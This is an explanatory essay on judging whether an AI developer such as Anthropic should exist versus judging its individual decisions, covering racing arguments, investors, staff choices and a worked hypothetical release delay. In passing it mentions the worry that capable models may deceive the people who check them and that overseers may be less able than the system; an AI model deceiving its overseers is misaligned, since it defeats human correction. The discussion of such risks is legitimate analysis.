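# Judging whether an AI company should exist and judging its individual decisions

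## Two questions people ask about an AI company

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced in April that it would share its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a group of firms including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase so that they could find and repair flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). It delayed access for the general public because attackers could also use the model to find such flaws.

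Suppose two people hear this news. One is glad that Anthropic exists. The other wishes nobody had founded it and thinks the world would be safer with one fewer company building such models. They can still agree that, once Anthropic had the model, it was right to hold it back. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the newsletter writer thezvi approved of the decision in terms both could accept. He thought all the alternatives were vastly worse, and he was happy with the course of events "given the capabilities involved exist", a condition that leaves open whether anybody should have built the model.

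People ask whether an AI company should exist and whether a particular choice it made was good. An existence verdict is a judgment on whether it is good that the company exists. "Should exist" can mean several things, so anyone giving an existence verdict has to specify which one they mean. A decision verdict is a judgment on whether one choice was good compared with what the same company could have done instead.

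The two verdicts differ in their baseline, the alternative course of events used to judge an effect. A common baseline for an existence verdict is a world without the company, where its staff, money and customers have gone elsewhere. The baseline for a decision verdict still includes the company. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everybody in April, it would have had the same employees, model and rivals, and only the sale would have been different. Because the baselines differ, a person can approve of the company but object to one of its decisions, or the reverse. An admirer of Anthropic may think that it trained the model too soon, or that it was wrong to lobby against some clause in a bill.

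People often mix a question about motive in with these two. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a forum post addressed to Anthropic's employees, Samin doubted that the company as an institution cares about the dangers it talks about. A commenter asked him to separate whether Anthropic's work on making models more capable helps humanity survive from whether the people there are trying to help. The commenter felt sure that they were trying but unsure that they were helping. Judging a company or one of its decisions doesn't establish the character of the people behind it, since sincere people can found a harmful company and cynical people can make a good decision.

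### The company and the danger

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. That level keeps rising, so a company that stopped training new models would soon stop being a frontier developer. Staying at the frontier is very expensive. As Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sets out why the company exists, explains, models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them, and the computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Researchers call these predictable relationships between computation and performance scaling laws.

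Catastrophic risk from AI means the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Biased answers and invented facts are real harms, but the term doesn't cover them. Anthropic describes two sources of catastrophic risk. The technical source is that nobody yet knows how to train a very capable system to behave well reliably, and the people checking the system may be less able than it is. Anthropic compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. The social source is that fast progress could disrupt employment and the balance of power between nations, and competition could push companies or governments into using systems they have no good reason to trust. Each source makes the other worse,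 since people in a hurry build less carefully.

Anthropic laid out a range of possibilities for how bad the danger is, without claiming to know which is true, and gave itself a different job in each. If existing safety methods are already nearly sufficient, its safety work mostly speeds up the benefits of AI. In the middle of the range, its main contribution is to find safe training methods and spread them. If the problem has no solution, its job is to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions, so that they can stop anyone from building dangerous systems.

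Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. ControlAI, a campaign group critical of both companies, says in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led AI research at OpenAI before he left to start Anthropic in 2021. It also says that Jack Clark, who had built up OpenAI's press and lobbying work, followed him and took on the same work at Anthropic. Several of the founding team had worked out the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

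People have read this history in opposite ways. Supporters see people who understood the danger early and left to handle it better, while critics see the people who showed everyone else how to build the technology. Commenters on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early 2023 forum post by someone considering a job at the company, argued over whether it was fair to describe Amodei as a former head of safety at OpenAI. One who had looked up his career said that he led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then set the overall direction of research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is accurate to describe him either as a former head of safety or as the person who led the GPT work.

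### The argument for a safety-focused company at the frontier

Anthropic's case begins with its founders' view that safety research has to take place on the strongest models. Anthropic gave several reasons. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how a safety method changes as models grow, because the models that worry them most do not exist yet. And if large models prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from those models.

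That much would justify a laboratory. The reason to make it a company is money. In the discussion under *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, the post's writer explained that Anthropic did not expect charitable funding to cover the cost of even the best models at the time, let alone later ones, so it needed investors and revenue.

The next part of the case, which Amodei calls the race to the top, is that Anthropic competes at the frontier so that its safety practices raise the standard for its rivals. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei restated this in October in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, saying that the strategy works only if the company practising it is at the frontier. This is plausible because a developer can dismiss an onlooker's proposed safety rule as unworkable, but doing so is harder when a competitor is selling a leading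 model under the same rule.

Governments also treat a company that builds the most capable models as a major stakeholder in policy, and the company can use that position to ask for rules. In June 2026, for instance, Amodei published an essay on AI policy and a legislative proposal for testing frontier models, and promised substantial money to back it.

All of this rests on a premise about what would happen if Anthropic did not build frontier AI. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The premise matters because the company admits that its presence has a downside. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety-minded research from speeding up the use of dangerous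 technology, and that its strategy balances this concern against the risk of falling too far behind to do useful work.

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* lists the conditions under which the company would do more good than harm. There must be no obviously better route to alignment that avoids the largest models. Very capable AI must grow out of present methods, so that lessons from today's models carry over. If the company brings such AI forward by some months or years, it must bring the means of controlling it forward by more. The company must also stay willing to give up profit when safety requires it, and able to drop the whole strategy if a better one turns up. Staff also said the harm could be smaller than it appears, because a new competitor may draw away investors and customers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, and so add less to the total effort than its size suggests.

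### The racing objection

Critics weigh the same considerations and expect the opposite result, because they think another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. In their view, each release pressures rivals to respond, and each success persuades investors that there is money in the field. In the 2023 forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front for the sake of its research, but not at the front, so as not to speed up the race. The commenter thought this plausibly reasonable, but was frightened that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that professed the most concern for safety, appeared to be speeding up progress by racing each other.

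Samin also says that dozens of Anthropic's staff work on making models more capable because they believe it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, the company's reputation for safety has drawn some skilled people into the race who would otherwise have stayed out. He concludes that Anthropic's participation makes human extinction sooner and more likely.

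The objection also concerns respectability. A company that warns of catastrophe and builds the technology anyway may give the public and governments the impression that careful people have the risks under control. A commenter on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* used the word "safetywashing" for a company that does harm overall but publishes some good safety research, which earns it a reputation that helps it recruit talent and raise money. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, makes a similar charge in harsher terms. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, while using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. Its signatories are an unusual coalition that includes Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known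 for wanting AI to go faster.

Defenders usually answer that the race would go on without Anthropic. The person who replied to Samin called the company a middleman and argued that, without it, investors would still pay for research and researchers would still do it at other firms, which would lobby harder against regulation. The same person offered a rough calculation: if the world spends $200 billion on making AI more capable and $0.1 billion on making it safe, a company that brings those totals to $210 billion and $1 billion raises capability spending by 5 percent and safety spending tenfold. They thought it would be strange if the world could survive the original levels of spending but not the new ones.

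Another participant in the exchange rejected the premise of this calculation, that humanity's best hope is to solve alignment in time. He thought alignment was so much harder than building a dangerous system that most of the hope lay elsewhere, chiefly in some coalition of governments gaining the power to shut down AI research. Someone who believes that will consider a lost month a serious loss and the tenfold increase in safety research worth rather little. Much of the quarrel over Anthropic's existence comes down to whether safety is more likely to come from research or from extra time, and the company's conduct in any given week does little to settle that.

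### Who needs which verdict

Few people get to decide whether Anthropic exists. Its founders did, and a government willing to close it might. Everyone else has a smaller choice to make. Depending on the choice, it may help to judge whether the company should exist or to judge one of its individual decisions.

A person with a job offer from an AI company comes close to needing a verdict on whether the company should exist, since taking the job makes it a little stronger. Even then, the question quickly narrows to the kind of work involved. Samin tells people not to do capability work at Anthropic but does not object strongly to alignment work there. Several commenters on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* also thought the answer depended on the role, though one warned that a job with "alignment" in its title can still end up contributing to the AI race. An engineer who already works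 at the company and has doubts about next month's release needs a verdict on that decision before the release happens.

For investors, the choice became very public on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An investor who cares about catastrophic risk has to ask whether it is good for this company to have more money. That question is close to asking whether the company should exist, but it starts from the fact that the company already does. Donors to AI safety have more options. A donor who funds a campaign to close frontier developers is relying on a judgment that those companies shouldn't exist, whereas one who funds a watchdog wants regular judgments of companies' individual decisions and can leave the question of their existence unsettled.

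Legislators write rules for every frontier developer, so a favourable verdict on one company's choice may be of limited use to them. A writer for Just Security, a publication on law and security, thought Anthropic's choices over Mythos appeared reasonable but found little comfort in that, because current rules let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, and the next company's choices might not be reasonable.

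Rival developers have the least use for a judgment about whether Anthropic should exist. Managers deciding whether to copy one of its safeguards want to know whether the safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the race to the top depends on their concluding that they do. Rivals can also use a safeguard to sell against Anthropic. According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that competitors sometimes do this with the company's restrictions on biological questions, which are strict enough that biologists joke about them.

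## What it means to ask whether the company should exist

Someone who says that Anthropic should not exist may be criticising what its founders did in 2021, asking it to close this month, or objecting to laws that let any company take such risks. A person can hold one of these opinions and reject the other two. Whether the company should exist is therefore five separate questions, each with its own baseline.

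| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Should the founders have started Anthropic? | What the founders would otherwise have done from 2021 on |
| Is the world now safer with Anthropic than without it? | The present day, if Anthropic had never existed |
| Should Anthropic stop now? | Anthropic carrying on as it does today |
| Should the law allow any private company to do this work? | Today's rules, which allow it |
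| Should a given person work for Anthropic, fund it or buy its shares? | The same company without that person, who puts the time or money to another use |

A fair judgment of the decision to found Anthropic depends on what the founders could have known in 2021. The company's net effect is the difference in catastrophic risk between the world with the company and the world without it, which depends on how things turned out. Just as a careful driver can still hit somebody, the founders could have made a sensible bet that ended up increasing the risk.

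The question about the law is partly about consent. A surgeon who operates on a stranger without asking may improve the stranger's health and still have had no right to operate. Likewise, a company might lower catastrophic risk on balance and still have no right to decide for everyone how much risk to run.

### Carlsmith's answers

Joe Carlsmith, who writes on philosophy and AI risk, discussed most of these questions in a 2025 essay about leaving the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He was going to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the written specification for its behaviour.

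He believed Anthropic was net positive in expectation, meaning that its effect is good on average when possible outcomes are weighted by their likelihood. His main reason was that frontier companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. His examples included doing safety research on the strongest models, making the results public, and supporting good regulation and pauses. He judged that this outweighed what Anthropic adds to the race. But he was less sure of this than he would have liked, and he distrusted any story in which Anthropic does these things at a crippling cost to its business. That is a large reservation, because supporting a pause costs a company little when it is behind but a great deal when it is about to sell the best model in the world, which is when its support would matter most.

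Carlsmith then said that this answer did not settle whether he should work there. To a first approximation, he wrote, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But an employee's own work can counteract that harm. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he thought more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and they seemed to him to be doing the right thing.

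Suppose a researcher thinks Anthropic makes the world more dangerous, and the company offers her a job testing whether its models deceive the people who check them. She could reasonably accept, because if she declines, the company will train the same models and someone less skilled may test them. An admirer of the company could reasonably turn down a job there because a government institute needs him more. Carlsmith expected that if he ever left Anthropic, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

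Some people will object that nobody should take part in a harmful enterprise, even when taking part improves the result. Carlsmith granted that this was a further moral question and didn't try to settle it in general. He relied on a fairly strong intuition about people he knew, which won't persuade a reader who has the opposite intuition.

He was much harsher about what the law should allow. He thought the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that no private company, and ideally no single government, should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Handing the work to a state would therefore not fully meet his objection. In his view, the medical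 and economic benefits did not justify the risk, and the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else would otherwise build it.

A reader asked Carlsmith why, in that case, he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. He replied that he supported the right kind of global ban but still wanted to think through what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need.

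Carlsmith denied that the case for a ban implied that Anthropic should close, because a ban would stop every company and closing Anthropic would stop only one. He considered an objection from decision theory that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, yet all of them would prefer that nobody raced. Some theorists hold that in such a case you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way you do. On that view Anthropic should stop, since it would like everyone to stop. Carlsmith answered that some competitors, judging by what they say, would keep racing whatever anyone else did. Their decisions don't follow from the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't in effect choose for them. He accepted that it might at some point be right for Anthropic to drop out alone.

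### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's models possible, gave safety-minded staff the opposite advice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He granted that people who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders do, and said he was not passing judgment on them. As an alternative, he offered LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but it still lacked time and people.

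Carlsmith and Bengio give different advice, but both think that no company is ready to build superintelligence safely, and both see real advantages in working inside one. They disagree about how much a worried employee achieves there and how much that person could achieve outside. Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive for someone who could easily get a job at a place like LawZero than for someone whose next best offer is writing software for a bank. Bengio also runs an organisation that wants to hire the people he is addressing, which is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

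The effect of the advice depends on how many people take it. If one safety researcher leaves Anthropic, the company can hire another, who may worry less. If most of them leave in the same month, it can't replace them, and it will either slow down or carry on with hardly anyone left to object. Bengio was writing to all the safety researchers, while Carlsmith was deciding for himself. A mass departure might do good even if a single departure would do nothing, or it might be a disaster even if one researcher could leave harmlessly.

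People with similar fears about AI have made different choices about working at AI companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Some key staff who remained publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

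In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Bengio quoted Coxon, who similarly described the mood inside Anthropic as almost one of resignation.

Another employee, who joined in 2021, listed in advance some events that would make them quit. One was a severe or wilful breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Such a list gives the employee something to check besides their current feelings about the company, but it still requires judgment, since people can argue about what counts as a severe breach.

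### Founding as the decisive harm

Some critics think that nothing Anthropic has done since 2021 matters as much as the decision to start it. One of them, in a history of the founders on the forum LessWrong, criticized them for scaling up the GPT models while they were at OpenAI and then for starting a company that promised safety but competed on capability. The critic argued that each of these acts brought dangerous AI so much closer that no later good deed could make up for it. On this account, Anthropic's later conduct was less bad but still added to the damage. The critic also told people who joined the company later that the complaint was probably not about their work.

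The GPT work happened at OpenAI and would have happened even if Anthropic had never been founded, so it counts against the founders and not the company. The remaining objection to the company is that it added a new competitor. The critic gave Anthropic's safety research almost no weight, partly because they thought nobody could control very capable AI well enough to stay safe. If that is true, almost any speeding up of AI, by anyone, is unforgivable. The harsh verdict on the founding therefore depends mostly on a belief about how hard alignment is.

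Another participant in the discussion thought people like the critic overvalue delay. This person argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main effect is that people who worry less build it instead, and the slowdown is a smaller effect. An Anthropic employee said that many of the history's factual claims were wrong, but didn't have time to go through them.

### Imagining the world without Anthropic

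Anyone who calls the company's founding harmful, or its net effect good, is making a claim about what would have happened without the company. Nobody can observe that alternative history, in which the people and money would have gone elsewhere.

Anthropic's founders had several alternatives with different levels of risk, and a person's verdict on the company can change from good to bad depending on which one they compare it with. The founders could have stayed at OpenAI. There would have been one fewer competitor, but OpenAI would have kept the people who led the work on GPT-3, and perhaps a stronger faction in favour of caution. They could have opened a small laboratory that studied other companies' models and never sold anything. The race might then have been slower, and their research might have been less useful. Or they could have started much the same company with more ordinary investors.

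Carlsmith pictured the AI industry with Anthropic and without it, and he felt worse about the version without it. But he conceded that the exercise might mislead, because one also has to picture what all of Anthropic's present staff would be doing instead. It is easy to forget that without Anthropic, many of its safety researchers would be working at universities, government institutes or rival companies. Some of them might be more useful there, because Anthropic now employs so many of the people who care about the problem. Critics can make the same mistake about the engineers who built Anthropic's models, who would probably have built models for someone else.

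It is similarly hard to say what Claude's customers would have done if the company did not exist. Many would presumably have paid a rival instead, but some would have bought nothing, since competition lowers prices and draws in new customers.

One forum commenter, unsure whether Anthropic had been good on balance, thought the right comparison was a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier. Would government testers have as much access to models in that world? Would anyone have held back a model like Mythos so that defenders could fix their software first? These are better questions than whether Anthropic sped up AI development, because people can't answer them without saying what the other companies would have done. An OpenAI employee said they were glad Anthropic exists because they didn't want their own employer to have a monopoly. Another person replied that such disagreements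 usually come from different estimates of how likely catastrophe is, since people who think the danger is large find compromises unacceptable that look sensible to people who think it is small.

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes back further and imagines a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on extinction from AI, never spoke to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. It objects that people who blame safety advocates for getting these companies started tend to assume the industry would have cared about safety anyway. The objection is fair and also applies to judgments about Anthropic. An invented history can show which assumptions a verdict needs but not whether they are true, and the post's author is wary of relying on it for more.

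Insiders' answers may also be biased. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explained that he quit Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better off. He pointed out that the company justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would lead instead. Its staff would find their own work harder to defend if they thought better of OpenAI, so they have a motive to keep thinking badly of it. He said he didn't see how much this affected his own reasoning until he left.

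Zarkesh's case against the company also needs a baseline. He argues that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without Anthropic, those developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead. They might have learned less that way, but Anthropic's existence would still have helped them by less than the full amount they learned from Claude. This reply is weaker against his other charge, that Anthropic's hostility to rivals and to China has held back cooperation, because it's not obvious that another company would have played the same role.

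### Stopping is still open

Anthropic has already been founded, so its leaders can only choose what to do next. Judging whether it should have been founded is still useful to someone thinking of starting a similar company.

Founding Anthropic and closing it now can deserve different verdicts because they have different consequences. Suppose founding it was a mistake because it drew in investors and made rivals hurry. Closing it tomorrow would not undo that. The investors have learned there is money in AI, the rivals have built their models, and the methods Anthropic published are in use. Closing could change only what happens from now on, and the company now has things it lacked in 2021, including the attention of governments and a large safety staff. Zarkesh takes roughly this position. He finds it hard to justify Anthropic's impact so far, but thinks the company is now extraordinarily well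 placed to influence how AI develops, provided it questions some of the beliefs that got it there.

It can also be right to start a company and later right to stop. Starting a laboratory to study large models may have been right in 2021, when the models could do little harm, and stopping may be right once they can do much of the work of building their successors.

The answer also depends on what stopping means. Anthropic could stop training new models but keep selling the ones it has. It could close and let its staff disperse, or another company could absorb it. One forum commenter, who thought creating OpenAI was a mistake, was asked to imagine OpenAI taking over Anthropic by force, which would end Anthropic but give OpenAI its engineers and computers. The commenter did not think this would make extinction less likely.

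Most people who want Anthropic to stop want its rivals to stop as well. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing everyone down. The signatories included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Benton added that companies could currently face antitrust liability if they agreed to hold back.

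A company that refuses to stop alone usually argues that it is more careful than its rivals or that stopping alone would change little. Bengio complained that every American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and at most one of them can be right. The second argument, however, can be true for every company at once. Anyone who sincerely makes this argument has a strong reason to want an agreement or a law, so it is fair to ask a company that uses it what the company is doing to get one.

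Carlsmith's answer to the prisoner's dilemma also depends on this, because he assumed that some rivals would race whatever anyone else did. By November 2026, according to Zarkesh, several companies had publicly argued for slowing frontier AI development, and OpenAI had published closely guarded measurements of its models' progress that could help the companies agree on a pace. If those companies mean it, an offer by Anthropic to stop when they stop has a better chance of working than it had in 2025. That still wouldn't mean Anthropic should stop first and hope the others follow.

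Governments can go further than any one company because a law can bind all of them. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) mentioned legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight is in place. A person can support such a law while thinking well of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. He thought Anthropic looked great if the problems were hard but solvable with its methods, and that things looked grim for everyone if the problems were much harder than that.

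### Tallinn and the other investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) gives the reported value of his stake as about $18 billion. People often ask him why he invests in something he fears, and he answered in some detail in a forum discussion.

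His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had declined to invest, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He also pointed out that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed most if AI moves fast. The investment is therefore a little like insurance, because it pays out in the circumstances that worry him most.

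Tallinn conceded that the criticism was fair under the decision theory Carlsmith discussed. If every worried investor reasons that someone else would have paid, together they fund much of the industry. He had also hesitated because investing would signal approval, and had discussed this at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thought it plausible, though he wasn't sure, that investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. A world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him, but he added that the difference might still become apparent.

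He is probably right that the same amount of money would have come from elsewhere. But he also believed that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, Anthropic would have been somewhat different with ordinary investors, perhaps less careful, and perhaps fewer safety-minded people would have joined. His money may have made the company better and made it easier for such people to enter the race.

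Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought made extinction more likely, or become biased in its favour. He didn't base this on decision theory, since he doubts that different people's choices are linked closely enough for the theory to apply. Tallinn's argument doesn't address the last reason, because owning shares may bias the owner's judgment even if the money makes no difference to Anthropic.

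Carlsmith accepted shares as part of his pay, at least for the time being, and acknowledged the conflict of interest. Staff who own shares lose money when they choose safety over sales. He weighed this against the good he could do by giving money away, and was frank that he also considered what the money could do for him and his family.

In December 2026 Tallinn called for a halt to AI training. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported him saying that people could keep using existing models during a moratorium. His call for a halt is consistent with not regretting his investment in Anthropic, because when he invested in 2021 he believed the company would go ahead with or without him, and a moratorium would also bind its competitors. His unease about private control also extends beyond one company. In *Anthropic's Elevator Problem*, Weinberg recalled his remark that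 the people who will decide the world's future would fit in an elevator.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and another early backer, has moved in a similar direction. In a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested to promote safety rather than racing, and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. The couple had moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This addresses the worry about their motives, but Anthropic keeps the money they invested.

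Somebody who buys a few shares today is in a different position from either man. Anthropic received the money paid for new shares at its stock market launch, but a later buyer usually pays another shareholder. The purchase helps the company only by supporting the share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money and to pay staff in stock, and one small buyer hardly affects the price. For such a buyer, Wei Dai's points about approval and bias are stronger reasons to refuse. Many people will own shares without ever facing the choice, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21 and anyone with savings in a fund that tracks the index will then own a small part of the company.

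## What makes a single decision good or bad

Judging one of a company's decisions is usually easier than judging whether the company should exist, because you only have to imagine one choice being different. But you still have to compare the decision with an alternative. Alastair Norcross argued in *Good and bad actions* (1997) that consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter morally, has no satisfactory way of calling an action simply good. Suppose a company delays a risky release by two weeks when it could have delayed it by six. The delay was better than no delay and worse than a longer one. Two people who disagree about whether it was "good" may agree on both facts but be comparing it with different alternatives.

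### Judging a decision step by step

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer plans to release a new model on March 10. On March 3, its testers report that the model can break into the software that controls power stations. The chief executive postpones the release by six weeks so that engineers can train the model to refuse requests to do this.

Anyone judging this should begin by writing down the decision, the person who made it and the date. The decision matters because the company made several about this model, and a critic who objects to training it doesn't yet disagree with someone who praises the delay. The person matters because a tester can only give a warning, while the chief executive can stop the release. The date matters because options expire, and by March 3 the company could no longer choose not to train the model.

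The next step is to list the options the company could really have taken at the time. It could have released the model on schedule, postponed it, cancelled it, or postponed it while letting power companies use it to find and repair their own flaws. It could not have released the model with a perfect safeguard, because nobody had invented one. Executives have a motive to make this list too short. When they say they had no choice, they may mean that the other choices would have cost them money, but an option belongs on the list even if it would lose the company a large customer. Critics can make the list too long by including, for example, a worldwide agreement to stop, which no company can bring about alone.

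Some options are awkward to list as alternatives because the company could have used them well but would have used them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) opens with a similar case. You are invited to an ex-partner's wedding, and the best thing you could do is go and be pleasant. But if you accept, you will choose to get drunk and ruin the day for everyone, which is worse than staying at home. Possibilists say you should accept because you could go and behave well, while actualists say you should decline because you would in fact behave badly.

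A company might likewise be able to use a six-month delay to make its model safer, but would actually use it to make the model more capable. It helps to ask who controls the engineers' work during the delay. If the chief executive does, a critic can fairly say that the chief executive could have delayed the model and made it safer. If a board orders the delay but doesn't control the engineers' work, it has to judge the delay by how the engineers would actually use it.

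The judge then has to keep to what the decider knew on March 3 or could easily have found out. People do this badly once they know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) found that people who had learned how an event turned out thought that outcome had been more likely beforehand, and overestimated what they would have known without being told. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. If a rival releases an equally capable model on March 20, many people will feel by summer that everybody saw it coming and that the delay was pointless. The company's documents from early March are a better guide to what it had reason to expect.

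Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. If the company had skipped its tests, the chief executive wouldn't have known about the power stations. But skipping the tests would have been a separate, earlier decision, and one could judge it in the same way.

After that comes the estimate of how each option affects catastrophic risk. Only one of the options ever happened. As Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, points out, an action that nobody performed has no consequences, so comparing it with a real one means judging what would have happened. For the invented company, suppose the estimates come out like this:

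| Option on March 3 | Catastrophic risk compared with releasing on schedule |
|---|---|
| Release on schedule | No change |
| Cancel the model | 0.1 percentage points lower |
| Postpone by six weeks | 0.5 points lower |
| Postpone by six weeks and give power companies early access | 0.7 points lower |

These numbers are much too large for one release, but they keep the arithmetic easy. Cancelling achieves little in this example because a rival will soon have a similar model, and it would prevent the power companies from ever using this one to repair their software.

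The chief executive's decision to delay should be compared with both the best alternative and the likely alternative, meaning what the company would probably have done otherwise. The best alternative was early access for power companies, and the delay was 0.2 points worse. If the company normally sticks to its schedule, the likely alternative was releasing on March 10, and the delay was 0.5 points better.

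Comparing a decision with the likely alternative shows how much difference it made. On its own, this comparison makes companies with bad habits look too good, just as a driver who usually runs red lights would earn praise for stopping at one. Comparing the decision with the best alternative corrects for this, but it makes nearly every decision look flawed, because hardly anyone picks the best option every time. Including both comparisons in a verdict can show readers that a company did much better than expected but could still have done better.

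Neither comparison ranks one company's decision against another's. Norcross argued that, strictly speaking, a consequentialist cannot call one action better or worse than an action by a different person or at a different time. A large developer's easy choice may remove more risk than a small developer's painful one, simply because the large developer's models reach more people. Saying which company behaves better requires a further standard, such as how much each gave up.

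In practice, nobody can estimate the risk of a release to a tenth of a point. People can often defend only a direction and a rough size, which they reach by asking how much the model would help attackers and how much of that help six weeks of work would remove. A decision also has effects besides changing catastrophic risk. A delay may keep a useful medical tool from patients, and a person could accept the risk estimate but think the delay did too much harm.

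The last step is to record the verdict and what would change it. For the invented company, the record might read: "Delaying six weeks was clearly better than releasing on schedule, but somewhat worse than delaying and also giving power companies early access. This verdict would change if the chief executive already knew that a rival was releasing an equally capable model the next day." In that case, the delay would have protected hardly anyone. It is best to write the record before anyone knows the outcome, because knowing it makes the decision much harder to judge fairly.

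### When a good decision turns out badly

Suppose that in May, after the delay and the extra training, hackers use the model to shut down a power station anyway. The chief executive may have decided badly, but the shutdown alone doesn't show it, since all the options carried some risk and the delay may still have been better than releasing on schedule. Many people would still conclude that the decision was bad because of outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out even when the outcome provides no new information about the decision.

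Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for outcome bias in five experiments. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. If the life expectancy of 70 is for patients who survive the operation, it gives him an average of 13.8 more years, against 10 without it. So the operation is a reasonable gamble, though a cautious patient could also reasonably refuse.

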